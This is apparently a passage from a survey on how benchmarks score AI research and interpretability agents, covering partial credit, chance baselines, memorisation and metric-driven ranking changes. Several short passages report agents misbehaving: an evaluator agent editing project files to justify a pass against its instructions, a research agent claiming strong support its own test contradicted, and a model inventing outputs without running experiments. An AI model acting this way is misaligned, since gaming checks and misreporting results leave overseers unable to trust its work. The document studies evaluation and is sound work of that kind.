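The utility rubric adds its component scores, so an agent with the right exponent and entirely wrong weights still gets four points for a valid, simple answer. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) multiplies its component scores instead. An agent analyzes data and states a finding, which GPT-4 compares with a reference. The references for 264 tasks come from researchers' analyses of real data. For another 903 tasks, a language model wrote the formulas that generate the data, so the answer is built into the data.

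The judge first splits both findings into smaller claims. Each has a context (where it holds), a set of variables and a relationship between them. The judge pairs claims whose contexts it considers equivalent and computes the *hypothesis matching score*:

HMS = context F1 × average over the pairs of (variable F1 × relationship score).

The relationship score is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a relationship that is broader than the true one but includes it, and 0 otherwise. If an agent names the right variables but reports that one rises with the other when it falls, the claim scores 0.

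In the running example, the score depends heavily on whether the judge treats two contexts as the same. The reference has two claims, one about countries outside South America and one about countries inside it. Agent A has a single claim about all countries. If the judge pairs it with the claim about countries outside South America, context precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and the total is 67. If the judge decides that "all countries" is a different context, there are no pairs and the total is 0. Agent B could get 100 if the judge accepts both of its slightly misplaced contexts, or 0 if the judge rejects both. The formula does not record that twelve of B's twenty countries were right. With a planted function, the evaluator could replace the yes/no verdict with the measured overlap.

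It makes sense to multiply the scores for components that are useful only together, such as an exception region and its output, and to add the scores for components that are useful separately, such as the two concepts of an entity module. Simplicity is valuable only when the answer is correct, so neither method suits it well. Multiplying the simplicity points by the share of correctness points earned would ensure that a simple but wrong answer gets no credit for simplicity.

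Products also make scores look lower. An agent that gets 0.8 on each of four components has an average of 0.8 and a product of 0.41. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the formulas might conclude that an agent scored by average is twice as good as an equally good agent scored by product.

### Separating weak agents

The main argument for partial credit is that exact scoring can't compare agents that all fail. *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes* (2024) argues that counts of exact recoveries don't measure how close the other answers came, and proposes tree edit distance as a remedy. In a user study by Matsubara and colleagues, normalized edit distance agreed with human judges significantly better than an existing measure did, which is some evidence that edit distance reflects what people mean by close.

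Kahlmeyer and colleagues provide a useful test. They ran five symbolic regression methods on 1,000 secret formulas and added ordinary linear regression, which always answers with a weighted sum of the inputs, as a baseline:

| Method | Exact recovery | Jaccard index | Average edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.29 | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 0.05 | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0 | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| Linear regression | 0 | 0.25 | 14.6 |
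| E2E | 0 | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0 | 0.13 | 37.0 |

The Jaccard index separates DSR, E2E and Operon, which exact recovery can't do. But DSR scores only 0.03 above linear regression, and E2E and Operon score below it. When the methods are ranked by edits, linear regression comes second and gplearn, which recovered one formula in twenty, comes last. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute linear regression's high Jaccard index to its compact formulas, since the other methods often produce large trees with many wrong parts. The partial scores therefore separate the weak methods, but they largely reflect the length of the answers.

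Correcting for guessing makes this clearer. With linear regression's 0.25 in place of the chance level, the corrected score is (s − 0.25) / 0.75. PySR's Jaccard index then falls to 0.32, close to its exact recovery rate of 0.29, and DSR's falls to 0.04. PySR's uncorrected average of 0.49 includes its correct formulas, although Kahlmeyer and colleagues read it as a sign that even the incorrect ones share half of their components with the truth. If the correct formulas score about 1, the incorrect ones average only about 0.28, the same as DSR. Evaluators should publish the failures' partial scores separately, because an overall average mixes near misses with successes.

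DiscoveryBench has a similar baseline, in which the model sees the question and a description of the dataset but no data. The open model Llama-3 scored 11.5 this way, and between 11.5 and 13.5 with the data under three standard methods. GPT-4o scored 0 without data because it declined to guess, so the baseline has to come from a model that guesses.

Agents may earn some of these points from the questions themselves. According to *GenoMAS* (2025), many DiscoveryBench questions name the variables, and some give the direction of the relationship, so an agent can earn a high partial score by repeating the question. The paper therefore looks separately at the questions that require discovery. It also averages three runs of the judge per task because the score is noisy, and warns that its scores are not comparable with the original ones because the judge is different. The original benchmark's best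 score was 24.5, from an agent that received its own score between attempts. *AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for research agents, includes the same tasks, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) gives the best result there as 33.7. Without a score for the newer agents when they are given no data, it is hard to say how much of the 33.7 comes from analyzing the data.

Partial scores can also fail to distinguish between methods that perform badly. In one set of results in *GESR* (2026), three of six methods have an average normalized edit distance of 1.000 on the hardest formulas. The measure is capped at 1, so it can't show which of the three came closest.

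### Penalties for vague answers and false additions

The main argument against partial credit is that an agent can earn it without knowing much. The agent learns from FIND's instructions that the function may behave differently on some interval. It could end every report with "the function may behave differently on some inputs", and a generous judge might give it credit each time.

A description that doesn't identify any input or output should earn nothing. An evaluator can enforce this by turning each description into a rule and scoring the rule's predictions. If a description allows k different outputs for an input and one of them is right, the evaluator can give it 1/k of the credit. An agent that says Peru returns "either Lima or undefined" then gets one half, the same as its average score if it picked one of the two at random.

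The score for a vague category should depend on how broad it is. DiscoveryBench gives half credit to any broader relationship that includes the true one, no matter how broad. Overlap divided by union gives broader categories lower scores, with 0.60 for Agent B's exception and 0.34 for the Americas. For concepts, near misses such as boat and airplane penalize breadth by lowering the precision of "transportation".

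A score should penalize each claim to discourage false additions. F1 does this, but the penalty is mild for agents that are doing badly. Suppose an agent has found one of two operations, so its F1 is 0.67. Guessing the other raises F1 to 1 if the guess is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong, so guessing raises expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is above one third. An agent that has found nothing has an F1 of 0, so guessing can't lower its score.

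An explicit penalty lets the evaluator choose that cutoff. Let c be the number of reference components found, w the number of false claims and n the number of reference components:

score = (c − λw) / n.

A claim that the agent believes with probability q is worth adding only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the agent should be more than 50 percent sure, and with λ = 3, more than 75 percent. The cutoff should depend on how the explanation will be used. A person who plans to check every claim can tolerate some wrong ones, so a low λ is reasonable, but someone who will act on the report without checking it needs a higher one. The evaluator should tell the agent the penalty λ in advance and keep negative scores, because if they are raised to zero, an agent whose score is already zero or below can add wrong guesses without lowering its final score.

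## Scoring claims about a network's internal parts

Two networks can produce the same outputs by different steps, just as mergesort and quicksort sort a list differently, so comparing outputs can't confirm a claim about how a network computes something. In a language model, an *attention head* is a small part that copies information from some positions in the text to others. A *circuit* is a set of heads and other parts that together carry out one task. An agent that explains a circuit says what each part does, so the evaluator needs a right answer for each part. To get these answers, researchers can build a network around a known circuit or use what human experts have published about a trained network.

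### Networks built around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

One such program returns, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Given c, x, a, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. It first marks each letter 1 if it is x and 0 otherwise (here 0, 1, 0), then averages the marks up to each position. In the compiled network, the first layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, does the marking, and an attention head in the second layer does the averaging. An agent that studies this network should report those two roles.

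Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that, unlike in trained networks, most of the weights and internal values in compiled networks are zero. Compiled networks also contain only the parts that the program needs, according to Sun and Toneva, so an agent never has to tell working parts from idle ones.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 new transformers to contain known circuits, 85 of them taken from RASP programs. Their method relies on the *interchange intervention*, in which the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces one part's output with what that part produces on another input. Suppose the first input is c, x, a and the second is c, a, a. The second has no x, so its marks are 0, 0, 0, and a program that receives those marks returns 0, 0, 0. If the network's MLP does the marking, replacing its output in the same way should make the network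 return 0, 0, 0 too. A network that computes the fractions another way might still return 0, 1/2, 1/3.

An earlier training method rewarded a network for matching the program after such replacements, but it didn't test the parts outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 in one part and has two spare parts. The spare parts can still affect the answer even if the network is perfectly accurate and the assigned part passes every test. Their stricter method also replaces the outputs of spare parts and penalizes any change in the result. They trained their 16 main models until both tests succeeded on 100 percent of the validation inputs, though the spare parts may still affect the answer on other kinds of input.

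### Recovering the program from the weights

If the reference is a program, the evaluator can ask the agent to reconstruct it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them into transformers, and trained a model to reconstruct the code from the weights. They tested it on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In one, the model predicted each piece of code given the true program up to that point. In the other, it was given its own earlier output instead, as it would be in real use.

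| Recovered program | Sees the true code so far | Sees only its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Is identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| Gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports about 30 percent for exact recovery and more than 70 percent for equivalent outputs, but these figures come from different columns. In real use, the gap is between 26 and 73 percent.

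Some of that gap is harmless. In one case, the original program takes the absolute value of a count, while the recovered one replaces negative numbers with zero. A count is never negative, so both give the same result. But a program that uses a different algorithm would also pass the output test, and Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how often that happened. It could be common, because in a sample of 10,000 of their programs, about 60 percent gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program, while only about 5 percent were exact duplicates.

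Exact matching can be unfair in the other direction, because two different programs may compile to the same weights, and nobody could then tell from the weights which was the original. To score the steps, an evaluator could compare the two programs' intermediate values or test both programs with interchange interventions.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small, ordinarily trained networks. Their method rewrites the whole network as a very long program, then removes everything that has little effect on the predictions. They call a program faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. The method often found faithful programs for networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, but failed for networks that couldn't.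 Nobody knows the true programs of these networks, so the 90 percent threshold measures only agreement in outputs. It is still better evidence about the network's steps than an output match usually is, because the program is derived from the network's own weights.

### Agents on constructed circuits

Khan and colleagues wrote role tags and descriptions for 84 small networks from InterpBench, which have 163 parts in total. They ran their agent on these networks with four different language models.

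The agent chose the right tag for 67 to 79 percent of the parts, depending on the model. Picking at random among the five tags would score 20 percent, but simple rules score much higher because some tags are more common than others. MAPPER, the tag for a part that transforms each position separately, is correct for 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 percent. Knowing the type of part helps further, because all 120 MLPs have one of three tags and all 43 attention heads have one of the other two. An agent that answered MAPPER for every MLP and AGGREGATOR for every head would be right on 104 parts, or 64 percent, without running an experiment. The weakest model's 67 percent is only about 3 points higher, so it is very weak evidence of skill.

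The written descriptions are harder to guess. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.59, and the model with 67 percent on tags had the lowest. On a subset with human grades, the judges and the humans agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

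Khan and colleagues also scored whether the agent could state what the whole circuit does, and it succeeded for 25 to 83 percent of the circuits. This score is a weaker test of the agent's claims about internal parts, because the agent also received five examples of inputs and outputs. It was also instructed to trust the examples if they conflicted with what it had found inside the network.

Success on constructed circuits may not carry over to trained networks. The agent had the highest description score on the constructed circuits when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on a 10-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, human raters accepted only one of its descriptions with Gemini, compared with eight with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ten parts are too few for a firm ranking. Some parts of the Llama circuit produce output that resembles the answer but barely affect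 it, and Gemini often treated these parts as causes. On the constructed circuits, Khan and colleagues asked only about parts that affect the output.

### Published explanations as the reference

For most trained networks, the only available reference is a human analysis. Haklay and colleagues collected six such analyses and tested whether an agent could reproduce them.

The best-known circuit is for *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The published circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads in seven roles. For example, "name mover" heads copy Mary's name to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from John. Haklay and colleagues use 18 of the 26 heads, covering six of the roles.

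The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, receives the list of parts and 20 example prompts. It studies each part separately. It can check which words a head attends to, see which next words the head's output makes more likely, or replace that output with one from another prompt. It writes a description of each part after an average of about 14 tool calls. Claude then sorts the parts into groups with the same function and describes each group.

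GPT-5 serves as the judge. It reads a description and picks the published role that fits best. Haklay and colleagues compute three scores:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of parts whose description the judge matches to the correct published role.
- *Cluster functionality accuracy* uses the group descriptions. If the agent puts two name movers and one other head in a group, and the judge matches the description to "name mover", the group scores 2/3. The final score is the average over groups, so a group of one counts as much as a group of ten.
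- *Component assignment accuracy* ignores the descriptions and asks only whether the agent grouped the same parts together as the experts did.

The last score needs a way to decide which of the agent's groups corresponds to which published group. Suppose ten heads have two published roles, X with seven heads and Y with three, and the agent also makes two groups:

| | Heads from X | Heads from Y |
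|---|---|---|
| Agent's group 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent's group 2 | 3 | 0 |

Pairing group 1 with X, which it overlaps most, leaves Y for group 2 and gives 4 + 0 = 4 correct heads. Pairing group 1 with Y and group 2 with X gives 3 + 3 = 6. The *optimal one-to-one matching* is the set of pairs with the highest total, so the score is 6/10.

An agent could beat that 0.6 just by putting all ten heads in one group, which would score 0.7 because it would match X. Haklay and colleagues group heads separately at each position in the text, which limits this shortcut but doesn't remove it.

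Chance levels also differ a lot between the six tasks. The table gives the expected component functionality accuracy for an agent that guesses each role with equal probability and for one that always names the most common role.

| Task | Parts | Roles | Even guessing | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 17% | 22% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 14% | 29% |
| Greater-than | 12 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
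| Acronyms | 8 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Colored objects | 27 | 3 | 33% | 41% |
| Entity tracking | 64 | 4 | 25% | 63% |

A score of 60 percent would be excellent on either IOI task, but a fixed answer would score higher than that on entity tracking. The greater-than task, in which a model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, is even easier. Its eight heads all have one role and its four MLPs all have the other, so an agent can recover both published groups just by separating heads from MLPs.

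Haklay and colleagues describe the agent's results as competitive with the human analyses, though rarely a perfect match. The agent did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass. The researchers then examined how meaningful this agreement with the experts was.

### Doubtful labels

Some disagreements came from the published labels. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. The label may fit better on the IOI sentences for which the head's discoverers chose it. An agent that reported "attends to the previous token less than half of the time"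 would describe the head more accurately on ordinary text, but the judge might not match that description to the published role.

The entity tracking task has the same problem on a larger scale. The model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The published analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they should attend to the correct object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. One head gave the correct object the most attention in 90 percent of cases, another did so in 2 percent, and 28 of the 40 did so in less than half. A head can contribute without giving the correct object the most attention, so the label may still be right for some of those 28. But heads with the same label can behave very differently, and an agent that described the differences correctly could lose marks for it.

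### Answers recalled from memory

An agent can also reproduce a published circuit without studying the network. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, with one example sentence and no experiments. Its answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in their published roles, although it also lists one under a second role. If that answer were turned into descriptions, it would score about 89 percent on component functionality. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, so it might have recognized some heads by their numbers.

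Nothing in the agent's normal work made this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, it rarely used the published terms, and its explanations didn't exactly match the published ones. On entity tracking, it said it didn't know the circuit, but it could still guess a mechanism broadly like the published one.

To find out whether the agent was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the IOI task. They shuffled each result and mixed it with the real one:

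(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the agent sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only shuffled numbers. As α rose, accuracy hardly changed at first and fell clearly only above 0.7. The fall suggests that the agent relied on its experiments, since an agent that recited the circuit from memory would have done equally well with shuffled data.

The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because Claude could have filled the gaps from memory or still seen the pattern through the noise. Suppose a head gives Mary 0.9 of its attention. At α = 0.7, about 0.27 remains on Mary and about 0.63 goes to a random other word. The random word looks more important in a single prompt. But over ten prompts the random word keeps changing, while the correct name gets about 0.27 every time, so a careful reader could still work out the head's role.

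Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing circuits that can't have been described in the model's training data. Khan and colleagues left the IOI networks out of their benchmark for this reason, and the paper describing their Llama circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested on it. Evaluators can also renumber the heads within each layer, which doesn't change what the network computes. A model that has memorized "layer 9, head 9 is a name mover" would then have to find the head again, although it could still use what it had memorized about which roles to look for.

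### Swapping two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output.

A head has two sets of weights. One determines which words it attends to, and the other determines what it copies from them. The researchers exchange the attention weights of two heads and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move. They then do the same with the copying weights. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two changes:

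distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (change from swapping attention + change from swapping copying).

The researchers measure each change as a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. They use 40 examples for every pair of heads.

The *silhouette score* then rates how tight the agent's groups are. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

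s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. If the agent had put it in the other group, the two distances would swap and it would score about −0.75. The score for the whole grouping is the average over heads.

On the five reported tasks, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and some runs did much better than others. On four of the tasks, runs with tighter groups tended to agree more with the experts, but on IOI in Pythia-160M the rank correlation between tightness and agreement was only 0.03.

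The swap test measures only whether heads belong together, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as punctuation detectors would score the same as one that described them correctly. An agent could also match the experts' score by reciting a published circuit from memory. Because the test covers only attention heads, it can't score groupings in the greater-than circuit, where all eight heads share a role.

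Low distances can be misleading too. If two heads barely affect the output, swapping them changes little, even if they do different things. Two heads with the same role in different layers may look far apart because each takes its input in a different form. Even the experts' groups scored only 0.02 on colored objects, and without a known answer, we can't tell whether the groups or the distances are wrong. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. Running it on the InterpBench networks, where the roles are known, would test it directly.

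### Scoring the research process

These scores don't measure whether the agent tested its claims. Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 constructed circuits. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both described the circuit's overall task correctly 76.7 percent of the time. But Claude Code changed something inside the network to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

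Descriptions of individual parts can also score well without a test. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from their agent, its description scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. They therefore had people grade the agent's planned tests from 0 to 2, according to whether each would support or refute the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, averaging 1.71, but only 52 percent of its code ran without an error. An evaluator needs to score both the plan and whether its code runs, because a test that never runs provides no evidence.

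*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that evaluates whole research projects by rerunning them. The paper tests this evaluator on 30 interpretability projects: ten replications of known findings by agents, ten investigations of open questions by agents, and ten published human projects. The evaluator answers a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the code runs, whether the conclusions match the results, and whether the finding holds on a new model. To check reproducibility, it repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

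In a replication of the IOI circuit, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit had scored −4.2 percent of the full model's performance in the agent's own test. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. A judge that only compared the agent's final explanation with the published one could have given it full marks.

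The evaluator agreed with human experts on 86.4 percent of the checklist answers for replications and 80.5 percent for each of the other two groups. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average. It found 67 of the 87 problems the humans found and 51 they had missed.

These agreement figures are not corrected for chance. The evaluator passed about three-quarters of the items. If the humans did too, two graders answering at random at that rate would agree about 63 percent of the time, and the evaluator's kappa would be only about 0.5. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them graded each project, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

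In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it tended to give a pass when a question was ambiguous. Even a reliable process score would not show that an explanation is true. On a constructed circuit, an evaluator could score the process and the answer separately and measure how often a sound investigation ends with the wrong mechanism.

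## How the metric changes which agent looks best

Suppose agents P and Q explain the same set of planted functions. P's explanations are exactly right for half of the functions and wrong on every input for the other half. Q never gets a function exactly right, but each of its explanations is right on 80 percent of inputs. With test inputs drawn at random, the two agents would get these scores:

| Score | P | Q |
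|---|---|---|
| Average share of inputs matched | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of functions with 3 out of 3 inputs matched | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Share of functions with 10 out of 10 inputs matched | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Share of functions with at least 8 out of 10 inputs matched | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, Q passes a function with probability 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of test inputs. P scores one half however many inputs are used, because none of its explanations is partly right. Q's pass probability is about 0.51 with three inputs and 0.41 with four, so two evaluators could apply the same rule to the same explanations and name different winners.

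Published comparisons are harder to interpret than this one because the agents usually perform more similarly and the metrics often differ in several ways at once.

### FIND's two scores for string functions

FIND's results are from 2023, and the models in them are long out of date. They are still useful because the string functions have two scores, one from running the agent's code and one from the unit test on its description. Schwettmann and colleagues report these figures for agents that chose their own inputs:

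| Agent's model | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, unit test | Entities, unit test | Relations, unit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

On strings, both tests rank GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the Llama models last, but GPT-4 fails on most string functions by one test and does well on most of them by the other.

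Part of that difference probably arises because the language columns seem to be average accuracies, while the code columns seem to be pass rates. The Llama models score 0.33 on strings, which is the chance level for accuracy. If the column showed the share of descriptions above FIND's 0.33 threshold, a guesser would score about 0.44. An agent that was right on 82 percent of inputs for every function would match all ten test strings only 14 percent of the time, so 0.82 and 0.23 are closer than they look.

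The size of GPT-4's lead also depends on which score is used. Its code passes 1.8 times as often as GPT-3.5's, but its raw unit-test score is only 1.2 times as high. After the correction for guessing, GPT-4's unit-test score is 0.73 and GPT-3.5's is 0.49, a ratio of 1.5.

A single overall figure for GPT-4 requires two more choices:

| GPT-4's average | Strings scored by code | Strings scored by unit test |
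|---|---|---|
| Each of the four categories counts equally | 0.475 | 0.62 |
| Each function counts equally | 0.32 | 0.58 |

None of these matches the paper's statement that its best agent failed on 48 percent of functions, which implies a 52 percent success rate. The closest figure to 48 percent is 0.475, but that is a success rate.

The weighting can change which agent ranks higher. GPT-3.5 scored below both Llama models on relations. If entities and relations count equally, Llama-2-70b leads GPT-3.5 by 0.405 to 0.38. If each of the 275 modules counts equally, GPT-3.5 leads by 0.385 to 0.375. These gaps are too small to show which agent is better. Llama's lead on relations is also unlikely to come from better experiments, because Schwettmann and colleagues found that Llama-2 often invented a function's outputs without running it.

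The agent's starting information had a larger effect than any of this. In a non-interactive condition modeled on an earlier method called MILAN, the language model received ten fixed inputs with their outputs and could not test others. Two of the ten were related to the function. This raised GPT-4's score on entities from 0.56, when it chose its own inputs, to 0.89, but lowered its score on relations from 0.78 to 0.74. Agents tended to start with common words such as apple, dog and car, which give no information about a module that responds to arachnids. When agents received the ten examples and could also run experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 0.88 on entities and GPT-4 scored 0.89, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.17 to 0.01.

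### The right formula or the closest fit

Rankings reverse more clearly in equation-discovery benchmarks, because these often score both a recovered formula's form and its fit to data. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) has 239 problems with known equations. The systems it tests receive a dataset and don't choose their own experiments, so they are not interpretability agents, but the scoring problem is the same.

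For *symbolic accuracy*, GPT-4o judges whether the formula has the same form as the true one, ignoring the values of constants. One measure of fit is the share of problems on which the formula stays within 10 percent of the true value at every test point. The table compares two methods that both use GPT-4o-mini. In LLM-SR, the language model uses its scientific knowledge to write formulas as Python functions and revises them against the data. LaSR uses the model to guide an evolutionary search built on PySR.

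| Problems | Method | Symbolic accuracy | Within 10% at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 transformed versions of known physical models | LaSR | 6.31% | 50.45% |
| | LLM-SR | 31.53% | 39.64% |
| 25 new problems in materials science | LaSR | 28.12% | 72.04% |
| | LLM-SR | 20.24% | 88.28% |

On the transformed equations, LaSR fits 12 more problems than LLM-SR but recovers the right form on 28 fewer. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, probably don't explain this. Two of the paper's authors checked a sample of 130 problems, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 94.6 percent. At that error rate, about 12 of the 222 verdicts on these two methods would be wrong, and LLM-SR would still be well ahead even if all 12 had favored it.

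LaSR's search keeps changing a formula to improve its fit, and a formula of the wrong form can fit very well. LLM-SR can draw more directly on the language model's knowledge of physics, which should help when the answer is a known equation in a new arrangement. This could plausibly explain why LLM-SR does better on form and LaSR on fit for the transformed equations, except with GPT-3.5, where LaSR leads on both. But the pattern reverses in materials science, where LaSR does better on form and LLM-SR on fit. The difference in form there is only about two problems, though it favors LaSR with all three language models tested.

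Two measures of fit can also rank agents differently. LLM-SR's error stayed within 10 percent at every point on 24 of the 36 chemistry problems with Llama-3.1-8B and on 19 with GPT-4o-mini, but its normalized squared error was about half as large with GPT-4o-mini. The 10 percent rule depends on the worst point in each problem, while squared error is averaged over points.

*LLM-SRBench* reports that symbolic accuracy correlates strongly with fit on data from outside the original range, and cites this as support for its judge. Even with a strong correlation, the two measures can disagree about which systems are best. When the ordinary test scores for the benchmark's 12 combinations of method and language model are averaged over the four fields of new problems, symbolic accuracy and fit rank 57 of the 63 untied pairs the same way. Among the six combinations with the best fit, however, they disagree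 on 5 of 15 pairs. Most of the agreement comes from separating good systems from bad ones, which an evaluator could do with either score.

Rankings are even less reliable when scores are low. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reported symbolic accuracy below 10% across several methods on the 128 new problems. With that many problems, a lead of two percentage points is a difference of two or three problems.

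### One benchmark with several scoring rules

In NewtonBench, an agent runs experiments to discover a physical law that the benchmark's builders have altered so that the agent can't just recall the textbook version. The benchmark has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and according to *Model Discovery Agent*, the main measure of success is whether the agent's equation is symbolically equivalent to the hidden one. Later papers use the same tasks and similar names for their scores, but those scores are not always the same measure.

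*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses Gemini 4 Argon to judge symbolic accuracy. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) keeps GPT-4.1's verdicts, which were made at a setting that allows some randomness. It warns that these verdicts are a judge's opinion and not a proof of equivalence. A difference between the two papers' figures could come from the agents or from the judges.

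*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) calls symbolic accuracy stricter than numerical exactness, since an accurate approximation can have the wrong form. Symbolic accuracy is also more lenient in one respect, because it ignores the values of constants. If the law is y = 3x², an agent that submits y = 5x² gets full marks for form, although its predictions are 67 percent too high. An agent that submits a long polynomial within 1 percent of the truth gets no marks for form.

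For fit, these papers use the *root mean squared logarithmic error* (RMSLE), which compares the logarithms of predicted and true values, so that a few very large values don't dominate. The version in *Explore, Then Commit* is

RMSLE = √( average of [log(1 + |prediction|) − log(1 + |truth|)]² ).

Because the absolute values remove the sign, an agent that reports a repulsive force of the right strength where the true force is attractive has an error of zero. The official scoring code also filters outliers, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. If this filter applies to individual test inputs, it could discard a rare region where the agent's law fails badly, which matters most for a function with an exception.

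Failed submissions can also change which agent ranks higher. *Explore, Then Commit* averages RMSLE only over trials with a finite error, and reports how many trials that leaves. Suppose agent A submits ten working laws, nine with an error of 0.05 and one with an error of 2. Agent B submits five laws with an error of 0.04 and five that crash. A's average is 0.245 and B's is 0.04, so B looks better. The paper also reports the share of all trials with an error below a threshold, counting failures as misses. With a threshold of 0.1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5.

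### Mean run against best run

Language models give different answers on different runs, so an evaluator can report an agent's average score or its best one. Haklay and colleagues report both scores for their circuit agent and for the one-shot system, which reads a fixed set of results. The score measures how tight each system's groups of attention heads are under the swap test, and higher is better.

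| Task | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 ± 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

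On IOI in GPT-2 small, the agent does better on average, but the one-shot system's best run beats the agent's best run and equals the human experts' score of 0.21.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs were independent. For each task, each system produced three analyses, and Claude grouped each analysis five times, giving 15 groupings. If the ± figures are standard deviations and all 15 groupings were independent, the agent's lead of 0.11 would be 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. If the five groupings of each analysis were practically identical, there would be only three independent runs per system, and the 95 percent interval for the lead would be about −0.14 to 0.36. The truth is somewhere between these cases, so the agent may well be better on average, but the data don't establish it.

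The best runs are weaker evidence because each is a single result. If scores were normally distributed and runs were independent, the expected best of 15 runs would be about 0.19 for the agent and 0.15 for the one-shot system, but the one-shot system actually had the higher best run. Its scores vary more, so its expected best run would eventually overtake the agent's, but only after about 200 runs. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

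Scoring agents by their best run favors those that were run more times. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* ran each NewtonBench task three times with its Gemini models and twice with Muse-Glimmer-30B, but it averages the runs, so the extra run doesn't favor the Gemini models. If it had reported the best run, a model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt would be expected to score 66 percent with three attempts and 51 percent with two.

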